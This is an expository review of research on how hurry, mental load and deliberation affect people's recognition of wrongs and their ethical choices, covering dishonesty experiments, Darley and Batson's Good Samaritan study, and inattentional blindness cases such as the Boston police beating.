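# Time pressure, mental load and deliberation in ethical recognition and choice

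## How researchers separate quick from considered moral responses

People often make ethical decisions in a hurry or while thinking about something else. Psychologists, economists and management scholars study whether people short of time or attention overlook a wrong, judge it differently, or behave worse or better than they would after some thought. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants can lie for money, share money with strangers or judge invented dilemmas. A smaller part comes from workplaces. Researchers have recently begun to study similar questions in AI models that write out reasoning before they answer.

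A nurse who is late for a ward round passes a colleague filling in a patient's chart with blood pressure readings he never took. She walks on and tells no one. Her haste could have led to this in four ways. She may have noticed only that he was writing. She may have noticed that he had no cuff with him but assumed, without stopping to think, that he was catching up on paperwork. She may have judged that he was doing something wrong but chosen to go to the ward round because patients were waiting there too. Or she may have decided to report him, but the shift ended before she did.

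The right help depends on where things went wrong. A lecture on the dangers of false charts doesn't help a nurse who saw a man writing but didn't realize he was falsifying a chart. A shorter reporting form helps a nurse who has already decided to report, and a colleague who can cover the round helps a nurse torn between two duties.

The four steps of noticing, judging, choosing and acting roughly follow a model by the psychologist James Rest, whose components were moral sensitivity, moral judgment, moral motivation and moral character. In *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, Jordan (2007) reviewed attempts to measure moral sensitivity and argued that a failure can arise at any of the four steps, so addressing only one can miss the remedy. Rest and his colleagues did not think that the components occur in a fixed order. For example, a vague sense that something is off may send the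 nurse back for a second look. People who do well at one step also do not always do well at another. Jordan cites estimates that people's moral judgment explains only about 10–15% of the variation in their moral behaviour. Among first-year dental students, those who reasoned better about moral problems also tended to identify more of the ethical issues in a consultation (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among third-year students the correlation was 0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance.

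Moral recognition here means noticing that a situation has an ethically relevant feature, before judging it or acting. Rest's "sensitivity" also included the emotional response. To measure recognition, a researcher has to present a scene without revealing what is wrong with it, then ask open questions. In one such study that Jordan describes, television viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident and mentioned, on average, fewer than four of the eleven ethical issues in the way it was reported. Most experiments on time pressure measure judging, choosing and acting rather than recognition, because the experimenter explains the chance to lie or share before the clock starts.

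### Intuition and deliberation

In this research, intuition is a response that a person reaches quickly, with little effort and without step-by-step reasoning. Deliberation, which many authors call reflection, is slower, effortful thinking that compares reasons or options before a response. In their simplest form, dual-process theories hold that people respond intuitively by default but can endorse or override that response by deliberating, if they have the time, mental capacity and motive. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, add that intuitive processes are involuntary and mostly inaccessible to introspection, whereas people can often list the costs and benefits that went into a deliberate choice.

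Quick and considered thinking are two bundles of features rather than two separate parts of the brain, and the features don't always occur together. Moore and Loewenstein point out that a beginner at chess or on a bicycle has to think about every move, but practice makes the same moves automatic. An experienced nurse who spots a faked chart at a glance may therefore have developed that intuition through years of deliberate checking. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, note that in newer theories the relation between the two kinds of thinking is more complex than one simply overriding the other. Speed is also only a proxy for the kind of thinking used, since people make easy choices quickly either way.

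### Five ways to change how people think

Because speed alone is ambiguous, experimenters try to change how people think and then compare randomly assigned groups. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that pooled 73 experiments on self-serving lies. Thirty of the experiments used ego depletion, 14 used time pressure, 7 used cognitive load, and 11 used some prompt towards intuition. The other 11 compared people working in their native language with people working in a foreign one. The meta-analysis excluded studies that compared a control group with a group told to deliberate.

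To find out whether these techniques change thinking at all, Isler and Yilmaz tested most of them online on 3,667 British residents, using five puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball, and participants must work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 pence, not the tempting 10 pence. The puzzles are not about morality, but they have correct answers, which moral choices usually lack. Three of them also offered options that were neither correct nor tempting, and choosing one of those suggests carelessness more than intuition.

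| Condition in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment | Average correct, out of 5 | Participants with no careless error |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 2.2 | 80% |
| Answer within 10 seconds | 1.6 | 67% |
| Answer within 5 seconds | 1.5 | 65% |
| Remember a pattern of four dots | 1.9 | 81% |
| Remember a pattern of five dots | 1.9 | 79% |
| Recall a time when intuition paid off | 2.2 | 78% |
| Rely on emotion | 1.4 | 73% |
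| Rely on reason | 2.3 | 79% |
| Wait at least 10 seconds | 2.2 | 78% |
| Wait at least 20 seconds | 2.3 | 80% |

Researchers apply time pressure by making participants respond sooner than they otherwise would, often within five or ten seconds and with a timer on the screen. They assume that the limit stops deliberation before it can override the first response. Many people miss the limit. Isler and Yilmaz's participants met the ten-second limit on 63% of questions and the five-second limit on only 30%. If researchers discard the late answers, the people who remain may be those who found the choice easy. A deadline can also cause stress or leave people unsure what they are choosing between.

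The carelessness shown in the table can make time pressure appear to change people's honesty when it doesn't. Suppose that 20% of people lie when they have time to think, and that time pressure changes nobody's honesty but makes one person in ten press one of two buttons at random. The share of lies rises to 23%, so time pressure appears to make people less honest. If 80% had lied with time to think, the same carelessness would lower the share to 77%, and time pressure would appear to make people more honest. Isler and Yilmaz add that time pressure does not always impair understanding in games about sharing money, so researchers have to check for the problem in each task.

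Researchers can impose cognitive load without limiting the time participants have to decide. Participants hold something in memory while they decide, typically a string of digits or a pattern of dots, which is supposed to use up the working memory needed to compare reasons. In an experiment that Moore and Loewenstein recount, people memorised either two digits or seven, walked towards another room, and on the way chose between cake and fruit salad. Those remembering two digits were much more likely to choose the fruit. On Isler and Yilmaz's puzzles, load had a smaller effect than time pressure but did not increase careless errors. Participants can avoid the load by not trying to remember the digits, so a good study checks their memory afterwards. Load may also make them take in less of the instructions or the scene in front of them, and the experimenter may then mistake impaired recognition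 for a change in moral choice.

Ego depletion is the disputed idea that exerting self-control leaves less of it for the next task. In studies based on this idea, participants do something taxing, or go without sleep or food, before they face a temptation. Researchers do not limit participants' time or memory during the choice, but assume that they have less self-control left to resist an impulse. However, tired or hungry participants may also be bored, inattentive, or annoyed enough with the experimenter to feel that they are owed extra money. The largest group of the pooled dishonesty studies used this method, so doubts about ego depletion also apply to much of that evidence.

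Experimenters can also ask participants to think in a particular way. Some have them write a paragraph about a time when their first instinct, or careful reasoning, served them well, while others tell them outright to rely on emotion or on reason. Neither method prevents people from thinking the other way, so both depend on participants being willing and able to do as requested. The writing task did not improve puzzle scores, and roughly a third of those who began it did not finish. The instruction to rely on emotion had the largest effect of any attempt to produce intuition. People told to use reason reported much more reasoning but solved no more puzzles. In a moral task, participants may also take "rely on emotion" as a hint to be kind.

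An enforced delay is a rule or instruction to wait or think before responding. It is meant to make room for deliberation, but it blocks only the immediate answer, and a person may spend the time cooling down, daydreaming or preparing an excuse. Isler and Yilmaz found that neither a ten-second nor a twenty-second delay improved puzzle scores, probably because people under no instruction already took about 19 seconds per puzzle. Isler and colleagues (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, had also found no benefit from a delay, but asking people to justify their answers did help. Many studies compare a hurried group with a delayed one and have no group without timing instructions. When such a study finds a difference, Isler and Yilmaz's results suggest that the hurry produced it, so the difference should not count as evidence that extra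 thought changed anyone's mind.

### Two rival expectations

A customer pays for a three-dollar coffee with a five-dollar bill. The cashier mistakes it for a twenty and hands back seventeen dollars, while another customer waits to order. Köbis and colleagues use this case to ask whether people tend to act honestly or dishonestly when they have no time to think.

One answer is that self-interest comes first and reflection restrains it. Moore and Loewenstein argue this about professionals with conflicts of interest, such as doctors who earn more when they treat more. In their account, such people feel the pull of their own gain automatically but usually have to think to take their obligations into account. Without that thought, the obligations do not affect the decision. Moore and Loewenstein do not claim this for every conflict of interest or every person. Research on honesty has a corresponding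 idea, the view that honesty results from actively resisting temptation. Greene and Paxton (2009) named this the "Will" hypothesis in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*.

The opposite view is that people's first impulse is decent. Greene and Paxton's "Grace" hypothesis holds that honest people are honest because they are not tempted, and so have nothing to resist. Another argument is that lying takes more effort, because people already have the truth in mind but must construct a lie. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) asked a similar question about cooperation: whether people are selfish until they control themselves or cooperative until they reflect. They cautioned that a cooperative impulse need not be inborn, since culture and social learning could have shaped it (Stanford Graduate School of Business,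 2014). The management scholar Chen-Bo Zhong argued in an interview with the Rotman School of Management that imagining a lie stirs feelings, such as guilt, that make people less likely to tell it. On this view, time to think can do harm because it lets people find a self-serving justification, so they can gain from a wrong while still seeming honest to themselves.

Hurried or distracted people should therefore cheat more if the first impulse is self-interested, and less if it is decent. The two camps disagree mainly about this impulse. They are closer on deliberation, since Moore and Loewenstein also think it often serves to justify a decision already made.

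Greene and Paxton tested whether honesty takes willpower by having 35 people predict coin flips for money inside a brain scanner. In some rounds, participants recorded their predictions in advance. In others, they kept their predictions private and reported afterwards whether they had been right, which allowed them to cheat. Fourteen claimed implausibly high success rates, averaging 84%, while the fourteen with the lowest rates averaged 52%. If honesty takes willpower, the second group should have slowed down when admitting a loss they could have hidden. They took 556 milliseconds, against 580 when they had no chance to cheat, and showed no additional activity in brain regions associated with self-control. The first group took 800 milliseconds to admit a loss they could have hidden, against 611 when they had no chance to cheat.

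This supports the Grace hypothesis for the honest group, though the groups were small and Greene and Paxton sorted people by their behaviour without manipulating how they thought. The cheaters' slowness could equally reflect a struggle against temptation, as in the Will hypothesis, or just the time it takes to decide. Both hypotheses may be right about different people. A later paper, described in PsyPost's *Cognitive control serves to override the moral default*, argues that individuals differ in whether they default to honesty or dishonesty, and that self-control overrides whichever default they have.

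All fourteen honest participants said afterwards that they had known they could cheat. But the customer in the coffee shop may not have counted the change. Someone who pockets seventeen dollars without looking shows neither greed nor a failure of will, so neither expectation applies.

### Reading the numbers

An odds ratio compares the odds of something happening in two groups. If 40 of 100 unhurried people lie, the odds of lying are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If 50 of 100 hurried people lie, the odds are 1, and the odds ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of the ratio instead, which is 0 when there is no difference. Köbis and colleagues report a log odds ratio of 0.38 for one set of studies, which is an odds ratio of about 1.46. That would raise the number of liars from 40 in 100 to about 49. A 46% increase in the number of liars, rather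 than in the odds, would give 58.

Hedges's g is a standardised difference, which puts results from different tasks on one scale. It is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for small samples. If hurried people report an average die roll of 4.4 and unhurried people 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.6, g is about 0.25. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 60% of the hurried group would score above the unhurried average, and the two groups would still overlap heavily.

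A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A factor of 6 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are six times as probable if haste has no effect as they are under a stated alternative. Someone who began with even odds should now hold odds of six to one in favour of no effect. A factor near 1 means that the data are about equally probable under both hypotheses, so the study is inconclusive. An ordinary non-significant result does not distinguish evidence of no effect from inconclusive data, which is a problem in a field with many null findings.

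In a preregistered replication, researchers repeat an earlier experiment after recording their hypothesis, sample size, rules for excluding participants, and analysis. This stops them from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. This matters because a researcher who runs twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

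## Hurry and helping in the Good Samaritan study

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) put a man who seemed ill in the path of participants who thought they were only walking to another building. These participants could therefore fail to recognise that they had a decision to make, unlike those in most experiments on time pressure.

Darley and Batson took the idea from the parable of the Good Samaritan in Luke's gospel. Robbers leave a traveller half dead by the road. A priest and a Levite (a temple assistant) see him and pass by, but a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops and looks after him. Darley and Batson imagined the priest and the Levite as busy men with their minds on religion, and the Samaritan as a man with few appointments to keep. They predicted that hurry would reduce helping and that religious thoughts would not increase it. They also expected people who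 valued religion for its own sake, or as a search for meaning, to help more often than people who valued it for the benefits it brought them.

### The walk through the alley

Sixty-seven students at Princeton Theological Seminary filled in questionnaires about their religion. Darley and Batson scheduled 47 of them for second sessions, held over three days in December 1970 and supposedly about careers for seminary students. They later dropped four who had become suspicious and three whose sessions had gone wrong, which left 40.

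An assistant gave each student a text and asked him to prepare a talk of three to five minutes. Some students received the parable, and the rest received a passage about which jobs suit seminary graduates. The assistant then explained that the building was short of space, drew a map and sent the student next door to record his talk. In the high-hurry condition, the assistant looked at his watch and told the student he was late, people had been expecting him a few minutes ago and he had better hurry. In the intermediate condition, he said the next assistant was ready and asked the student to go right over. In the low-hurry condition, he said it would be a few minutes before anyone was ready, but the student might as well head over.

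The route led through an alley, where a man sat slumped in a doorway with his head down and eyes closed. As the student passed, the man coughed twice and groaned. If the student asked what was wrong, the man said that he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill and would be all right after a few minutes' rest. Darley and Batson wanted him to look as if he might need help but might also be drunk or even dangerous.

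The man was part of the experiment and did not know which instructions the student had received. He scored each student's response:

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Did not notice that the man might need help |
| 1 | Noticed that he might need help but offered none |
| 2 | Did not stop but helped indirectly, for example by telling the assistant in the next building |
| 3 | Stopped and asked whether he needed help |
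| 4 | Insisted on taking him inside, then left him there |
| 5 | Refused to leave him, or insisted on taking him somewhere else, such as the infirmary |

A student who scores 0 and one who scores 1 can look the same as they walk past, so the researchers sometimes had to rely on a questionnaire to tell them apart. The student completed it after his talk, and it included a question about when he had last seen a person who seemed to need help. If he did not mention the alley, the experimenter brought it up.

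### How much difference hurry made

Sixteen of the 40 students helped, counting any score of 2 or more.

| Hurry | Students | Helped | Share | 95% confidence interval | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 | 63% | 24% to 91% | 3.0 |
| Intermediate | 22 | 10 | 45% | 24% to 68% | 1.8 |
| High | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% | 0.7 |

Darley and Batson do not give the group sizes, but only groups of 8, 22 and 10 fit their averages and percentages. The middle group is so large because they made a mistake in the random assignment.

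The confidence intervals give the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with each result. When one of ten people helps, the true rate could be well below 1% or not far short of half. The study therefore gives some reason to believe that hurry reduces helping, but very little information about how much. Even the evidence for an effect depends on a few people. If hurry made no difference, a result at least as uneven as the one between the low-hurry and high-hurry groups would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Had one more hurried student stopped, the figure would have been about 14%, above the usual 5% threshold.

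Only 19 of the 40 students in the analysis were assigned to speak on the parable, but retellings tend to make the study larger and neater. *Take Time to Be a Good Samaritan*, Lyons-Padilla's summary for Stanford University, describes 67 students, all on their way to speak about the parable and all either hurried or unhurried. Darley and Batson report that on several occasions a student who was about to speak on the parable stepped over the man as he hurried past, but this cannot have happened often, because only four of the 19 were in the high-hurry group.

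### The parable as a reminder

Ten of the 19 students assigned the parable talk helped (53%), compared with 6 of the 21 assigned the careers talk (29%). The difference was not statistically significant. Darley and Batson acknowledge that students with the parable on their minds tended to help more. Yet they write that thinking about the Good Samaritan "did not increase helping behavior", and they treat the lack of a significant difference as confirming their prediction.

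The psychologist Anthony Greenwald objected in *Does the Good Samaritan Parable Increase Helping?* (1975) that Darley and Batson had mistaken "no significant difference" for "no effect". The data support his objection. The 95% confidence interval for the parable's effect runs from about 6 percentage points less helping to 54 points more. If the parable really raised helping from 29% to 53%, an experiment with groups of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in three.

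A Bayes factor leads to the same conclusion. It compares the hypothesis that students help at the same rate whatever their topic with the hypothesis that the rate for each topic could be anything from 0 to 100%. The data favour the second by about 1.2 to 1, which is hardly any evidence that the topic matters.

The reminder may also have worked better for students who had time to act on it. In the low-hurry group, the five students with the parable talk averaged 3.8 on the helping scale, and the three with the careers talk averaged 1.7. In the high-hurry group, the averages were 1.0 and 0.5. Eight people are far too few to establish this pattern, and the statistical test for it was not significant. Nine of the 19 students with the parable talk offered no help, so having the parable in mind doesn't guarantee that someone will help, but the study doesn't show that moral reminders are useless.

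### Not noticing, or torn between duties

Darley and Batson offer two explanations of why hurried students walked on, and they think that each fits some of them.

In the first, haste narrowed the students' view of the scene. Almost all the hurried students mentioned the man afterwards as someone who, on reflection, might have needed help, but many had apparently not realized this when they were near him. They saw a man in a doorway and either did not interpret him as being in distress or did not yet feel the sympathy that would normally follow. This differs from inattentional blindness, in which people completely miss a visible but unexpected thing because their attention is on something else.

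Other students seemed agitated and anxious after the encounter. Darley and Batson conclude that these students had decided not to stop. They had agreed to help the experimenter, who was depending on them to arrive quickly, but the man in the doorway might need them too. On this second explanation, they were torn between two people rather than callous. Many workplace deadlines create the same conflict, because a client or colleague is waiting for the work.

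A Macmillan textbook uses the experiment to illustrate the first step towards helping, which is noticing the situation, but only some of the hurried students failed at that step. Darley and Batson do not say how many failed to notice the man's need and how many noticed but went on, though their averages limit the possibilities. The four hurried students with the parable talk scored four points in total, and the six with the careers talk scored three. Only one of the ten helped, so he scored at least 2 and the other nine scored 0 or 1. To match the totals, four to six of those nine must have scored 0, for not noticing that the man might need help. The other three to five scored 1, for noticing but offering nothing.

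These scores do not show that hurry caused the failures to notice. Many combinations of scores could produce the averages for the less hurried groups, so we cannot tell how many of those students also scored 0. Whether a student scored 0 or 1 also depended partly on what he said later. A student who has just walked past a sick man and is now being asked about ethics has a motive to say he didn't realise the man was in trouble. Another may not have realised it at the time but sincerely remember a man in trouble when the experimenter asks.

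The two explanations make different predictions. If haste only narrows what people take in, it should reduce helping whether or not anyone is depending on them to arrive. If it creates a conflict of duties, it should reduce helping most when someone is depending on them to arrive.

Batson and colleagues tested this in *Failure to Help When in a Hurry: Callousness or Conflict?* (1978), with 40 students at the University of Kansas. They independently varied whether a student was late and whether he believed his participation was vital to the experimenter. Students who were late and believed they were needed seldom stopped for the person in distress. Lateness made much less difference among students who thought their participation hardly mattered.

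This favours the conflict explanation, though it doesn't rule out the other. A student who believes someone badly needs him may also concentrate harder on getting there and notice less on the way. The experiment was also no larger than the original, and it compared four groups.

In *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter of *Lack of Character*, the philosopher John Doris (2002) doubts that the Princeton students felt much of a conflict. They were volunteers earning $2.50, and he finds it hard to believe that they saw a weighty obligation to an experimenter they had only just met. He also thinks a slumped man would have been an unusual sight in suburban Princeton, and so a fairly clear sign that something was wrong.

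Doris is right that being a few minutes late mattered little compared with a possible medical emergency, and a student needed only a moment to ask. But the students were weighing a definite promise against a need that Darley and Batson had deliberately made uncertain. A person can feel torn between two duties even when one is plainly more important, though feeling torn does not make it right to walk on.

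### Later studies of haste and helping

No close, large replication of the experiment appears to have been published. A teaching video by Wills and Van Bavel of New York University demonstrates the procedure, but its accompanying graph on JoVE, a video journal, plots the averages from 1973. Lu (2022), in *The Good Samaritan Parable Revisited*, gave 93 Polish participants a written scenario based on the parable. He varied whether they were thinking about preventing losses or achieving gains, not whether they were in a hurry, and responses to an imagined encounter are weak evidence of how people act in a real one.

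More recent research has mostly moved away from staged emergencies. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion* (2025), a paper on young children's helping, describes contradictory findings in adults, with time pressure increasing cooperation in some experiments and selfish choices in others. Many of these experiments involve sharing money, where the opportunity to be generous is explicit and being generous takes no longer than being selfish. In the alley, by contrast, stopping would have made a late student later. Results from money games therefore wouldn't confirm the Princeton result or show that it was a fluke.

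Other researchers study a lasting sense of having too much to do, rather than being late for one appointment. Their findings also conflict. According to *Distinct benefit frames generate divergent effects of time scarcity mindset* (2025), some studies find that this feeling makes people more self-interested, while others find that it increases mutually beneficial cooperation.

How much time people feel they lose by helping may explain some of this. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* (2025) describes experiments in which some participants recalled an occasion when giving time to others had not felt like losing their own. They were then willing to give a friend more time than were participants who had recalled the opposite. This fits the conflict explanation better than narrowed perception, since everyone knew that the friend needed help. However, promising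 time to a friend is very different from stopping to help a stranger.

Researchers have studied helping outside the laboratory on a much larger scale, but the best figures concern influences other than hurry. In one study, described in an introductory psychology textbook from Macmillan, researchers and their assistants took 1,497 elevator rides in three cities and dropped coins or pencils in front of 4,813 passengers. Passengers helped 40% of the time when alone with the person who had dropped the items, and 20% of the time when five other bystanders were present. The evidence on how hurry affects helping looks thin compared with this evidence on the effect of other people.

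The same textbook lists not being in a hurry, and being in a small town or rural area, among the conditions that make help more likely. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Situationism and Virtue Ethics* (2014) adds background noise to the circumstances that affect helping. Noise could plausibly work like hurry, by leaving people less attention for a stranger. The difference between town and city is harder to attribute to pace of life, because cities are also louder, more crowded and full of strangers. It may even reflect people's backgrounds rather than the place they are in, since Doris mentions a modest relationship in one set of experiments between helping and the size of the community a bystander came from.

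### Situation and character

The experiment became a standard case in the debate over situationism, the view that circumstances affect behaviour far more than people expect and character traits explain less of it. Doris takes the trait of compassion to be a stable disposition to help when helping is appropriate and not too burdensome. He argues that if most people had this trait, trivial circumstances should not matter so much, yet being a few minutes late apparently made a large difference in Princeton. He also gives a more striking case from a shopping plaza, where 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a public phone helped a woman who dropped her papers, compared with one of 25 who had found nothing.

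Doris denies that people typically have broad traits, such as compassion, that show consistently across very different situations, though he does not deny that people have personalities. He says his case depends on a pattern across many experiments rather than on any one of them. That is reasonable, but a pattern of small studies with dramatic results is weaker evidence than it looks if similar studies with dull results were less likely to be published.

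In Darley and Batson's data, students in more of a hurry were less likely to help (a correlation of −0.37), while the three measures of religiosity were almost unrelated to helping (correlations between −0.03 and 0.06). These results do not establish that the situation mattered more than the person. With only 40 students, the study cannot rule out a true correlation of about 0.3 in either direction for religiosity, which is nearly as large as the one for hurry. The questionnaires also measured how the students were religious, not how kind, observant or brave they were. Hurry accounted for only about 14% of the variation in who helped, and hurry, talk topic and religiosity together accounted for about 18%. The rest could reflect character, mood, what a student happened to be looking at, or chance.

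A blog called The Underground Thomist defends character along these lines, and notes that hurry did not fully determine who helped. Its claim that a good many seminarians in a hurry helped is true only of the intermediate group, whom the assistant had merely asked to go right over. Its better point is that the students had conflicting duties, and one who hurried on because he had promised to help the experimenter may also have been showing a trait, namely reliability. His failure to stop would then be poor evidence that he lacked a stable character, although it may show that he gave his promise too much weight.

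Personality did seem to affect how students helped. Some stayed to take the man for coffee or tell him about Christ even after he assured them he was all right. Students with strictly orthodox beliefs were more likely to help in this way, and those who saw religion as a search for meaning were less likely to. Darley and Batson suggest that people decide in an instant whether to help, so that decision depends on circumstances, but they have more time to consider how to help, so personality can influence what they do. They formed this idea after seeing data from only 16 helpers, so it is a hypothesis for another study to test.

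People who learn about the experiment do not readily give up their belief in character. Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982), in *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, examined whether reading about it led people to treat hurry as an important predictor of helping in similar situations, and their subtitle refers to "weak generalizations". Readers' reluctance to generalize may be partly justified. The experiment makes it plausible that being late can stop someone with every professional reason to help from doing so, and anyone who judges a passer-by should bear that in mind. But Darley and Batson observed each student only once, in an alley. As Doris acknowledges, researchers would have to follow people through varied situations over many years to test directly whether compassionate people are reliably compassionate.

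## Failing to notice wrongdoing while attending to something else

Many of the hurried seminarians in Princeton saw the man in the doorway but did not realize that he might need help. People who are concentrating on a task can even look towards a fight or a theft and afterwards say that nothing unusual happened. Research on this effect, called inattentional blindness, gives the clearest evidence of how people can miss a wrong before any question of judgment or courage arises.

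### How a task hides an event

In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), people watched a video of two basketball teams and counted the passes made by one of them. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit walked into the game, faced the camera, thumped her chest and walked off. About half the people counting the white team's passes did not notice her. Hyman, Wulff and Thomas (2018) note in *Crime Blindness* that people who watch without counting find her obvious.

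The task makes the white shirts and one ball relevant, so the viewer follows them and ignores the players in black, who would only confuse the count. The gorilla is also black, so the viewer ignores her too, and has nothing to report when the experimenter asks whether anything unusual happened.

An attentional set is what a task has prepared an observer to look for. According to the textbook chapter *Failures of Awareness* (eCampusOntario), people who count the black team's passes are more likely to notice the gorilla because her colour matches the shirts they are following. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) found a large effect of this kind with a simpler display. Participants counted how often squares of one colour, black or white, bounced off the edges of a rectangle, and an extra shape crossed the screen for five seconds.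 Twenty-nine per cent of participants missed the shape when it had the colour they were following, compared with 87% when it had the colour they were ignoring.

People can miss something that stands out when they are attending to something else. In another experiment in the textbook chapter, people tracked black shapes and ignored white ones, and about 30% missed a bright red cross, the only coloured thing on the screen.

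Attention also has limited capacity, so a demanding task leaves less for anything else. Load and attentional set can therefore cause different mistakes at work. A clerk checking invoices for arithmetic errors is prepared to spot a wrong total but not a supplier that doesn't exist. Fewer invoices would leave him more attention to spare, but he still wouldn't be looking for fake suppliers.

### The Boston police case

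Late one night in January 1995, Boston police officers chased four suspects by car after a radio call that someone had shot an officer. The chase ended in a cul-de-sac and the suspects ran. Michael Cox, a black officer in plain clothes, went after them, but other officers mistook him for a suspect and beat him so badly that he missed six months of work. Officer Kenneth Conley ran past the beating in pursuit of a real suspect. Unlike his colleagues, he admitted being nearby, but insisted that he had seen nothing (WYSO, *Why Seeing the Unexpected Is Often Not Believing*, 2011).

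Investigators had reasons to doubt Conley. Officers had filed 20 or 30 reports that night without admitting that they saw the beating, and the official explanation for Cox's injuries was that he had slipped on ice. According to a book extract published by VPM (2010), prosecutors believed that Conley was protecting fellow officers. They indicted him in 1997 and never charged anyone else in the case. He was convicted of perjury and obstruction of justice and sentenced to 34 months. The conviction was overturned in 2004 because the government had withheld documents that would have helped him, so the courts never settled what he had seen.

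The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Daniel Simons had been using Conley as an example of inattentional blindness, but they worried that laboratory results might not apply to a man running through a city at night. So they and two of Chabris's students staged their own chase, reported in *You do not talk about Fight Club* (Chabris, Weinberger and colleagues, 2011).

Each participant ran alone behind a researcher on a college campus for about three minutes, staying about 30 feet back and counting how often the researcher touched his head. The counting stood in for Conley's need to watch whether the suspect drew a gun or threw something away. About a minute into the run, they passed three students staging a fight about 8 metres off the path. Two punched and kicked the third, with yelling and coughing, as the University of Illinois News Bureau describes in *Study suggests police officer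 wrongfully convicted for missing the ‘obvious’*.

At night, 35% of participants noticed the fight, compared with 56% in daylight. Darkness can hide a fight even from someone looking for one, so the night-time figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. The daytime result is stronger evidence, because 44% missed a fight they could easily have seen.

The researchers also asked some participants to keep separate counts for the runner's left and right hands, and others to count nothing. Those keeping two counts were significantly less likely to notice the fight. This comparison is the best evidence that mental load caused some of the failures, since the fight and the route were the same. According to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, a review of research on witnesses, 72% of people with nothing to count noticed the fight by day. Counting can't explain why the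 other 28% missed it, but they still had to run and keep their distance, and some may have been looking the other way.

Conley's situation differed from that of the participants in several ways. Chabris points out that Conley was running harder, had a fence to climb and was chasing a murder suspect. Simons (2011), in *If You Can't Notice a Gorilla in Plain Sight*, presumes that even fewer participants would have noticed the fight under such conditions. That is plausible, but other differences could have made the beating easier to notice. Dick Lehr, a former *Boston Globe* reporter who wrote a book about the case, put the distance at two feet or five yards, which would mean Conley was nearer to the beating than the students were to the fight. Conley was also a police officer at a crime scene, where violence was not surprising. Finally, the participants were not frightened, and the review of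 research on witnesses argues that such experiments must include stress before their results can properly be applied to eyewitnesses.

The experiment makes Conley's account believable but does not show that it was true. Simons says the researchers cannot be certain that Conley didn't see the beating.

### Crime blindness

Hyman and colleagues use the term crime blindness for failing to see a crime or accident that happens directly in front of one. They describe three experiments in which people watched a crime on video:

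| Crime in the video | What viewers were doing | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| A theft | Just watching | 90% |
| A theft | Counting something unrelated | 19% |
| Theft of a backpack in a busy hallway | Watching for a theft | Almost all |
| Theft of a backpack in a busy hallway | Just watching | About two thirds |
| Theft of a backpack in a busy hallway | Counting people in white shirts | Under 25% |
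| Kidnapping of a girl who looks uncomfortable | Watching for a particular bus | 35% |
| Kidnapping of a girl who fights and screams | Watching for a particular bus | 46% |

In both theft experiments, counting made people far less likely to notice the crime. In Wulff and Hyman's hallway experiment, several dozen people pass through and one man takes a pink, flowered backpack. A third of the viewers with no task missed the theft, so a crowded scene alone can hide a crime.

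Viewers who were looking for the theft noticed it. They picked the thief out of a line-up more often than the other viewers did, but they also picked out an innocent bystander more often. People who had counted white shirts could seldom identify anyone, though they were better than the others at recognising the white shirts they had seen.

Even a serious wrong can go unnoticed by people who are attending to something else. Screaming helped viewers notice the crime in the kidnapping video, but more than half still missed it. In another experiment, 65.5% of 174 people busy with a task failed to notice an assault on video (Cullen, Paterson and van Golde, *Does experiencing inattentional blindness for crime influence eyewitness recall?*). Adding a weapon to such a scene did not change how many people missed the assault (Cullen, 2020, *Inattentional blindness in eyewitnesses to crime*). People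 absorbed in one conversation typically notice their own name in another only about 30% of the time, and Hyman and colleagues know of no event or feature that is guaranteed to capture attention.

People can miss even a danger to themselves. In *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, Simons and Schlosser (2017) had 100 police trainees and 75 experienced officers approach a driver who had supposedly run a stop sign. A handgun lay in plain view on the dashboard. About 58% of the trainees and 33% of the experienced officers missed it, and whether the driver was calm or angry made little difference. The experienced officers may have learned where to look, or traffic stops may have become so routine that they had attention to spare. Because the study compared existing groups, it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

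Expertise does not generally protect people from inattentional blindness, though. Hyman and colleagues cite a study in which expert radiologists searching scans for lung nodules missed an unusual feature, and another in which most medical experts watching a video of a resuscitation failed to see the oxygen line come loose. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* adds the example of guidewires accidentally left inside patients by doctors, which are obvious to a radiologist looking for them but easy to miss for one looking for something else. Looking for the right thing seems to protect specialists, and years of practice at one search may help little with another.

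Failing to notice can also affect whether people help. In a field study that Hyman and colleagues mention, people using a mobile phone while walking were less likely to see someone in a leg brace who needed help.

### Missing the event or missing the wrong

Studies of crime blindness can count two different failures as one. A viewer may not have seen the man in the hallway take the backpack, or may have seen him take it and assumed it was his. Similarly, someone waiting for the bus may have watched a woman lead a girl away by the hand and assumed they were grandmother and grandchild. To tell the two failures apart in the backpack case, a researcher would have to ask viewers, before mentioning a theft, whether they saw anyone pick up a bag.

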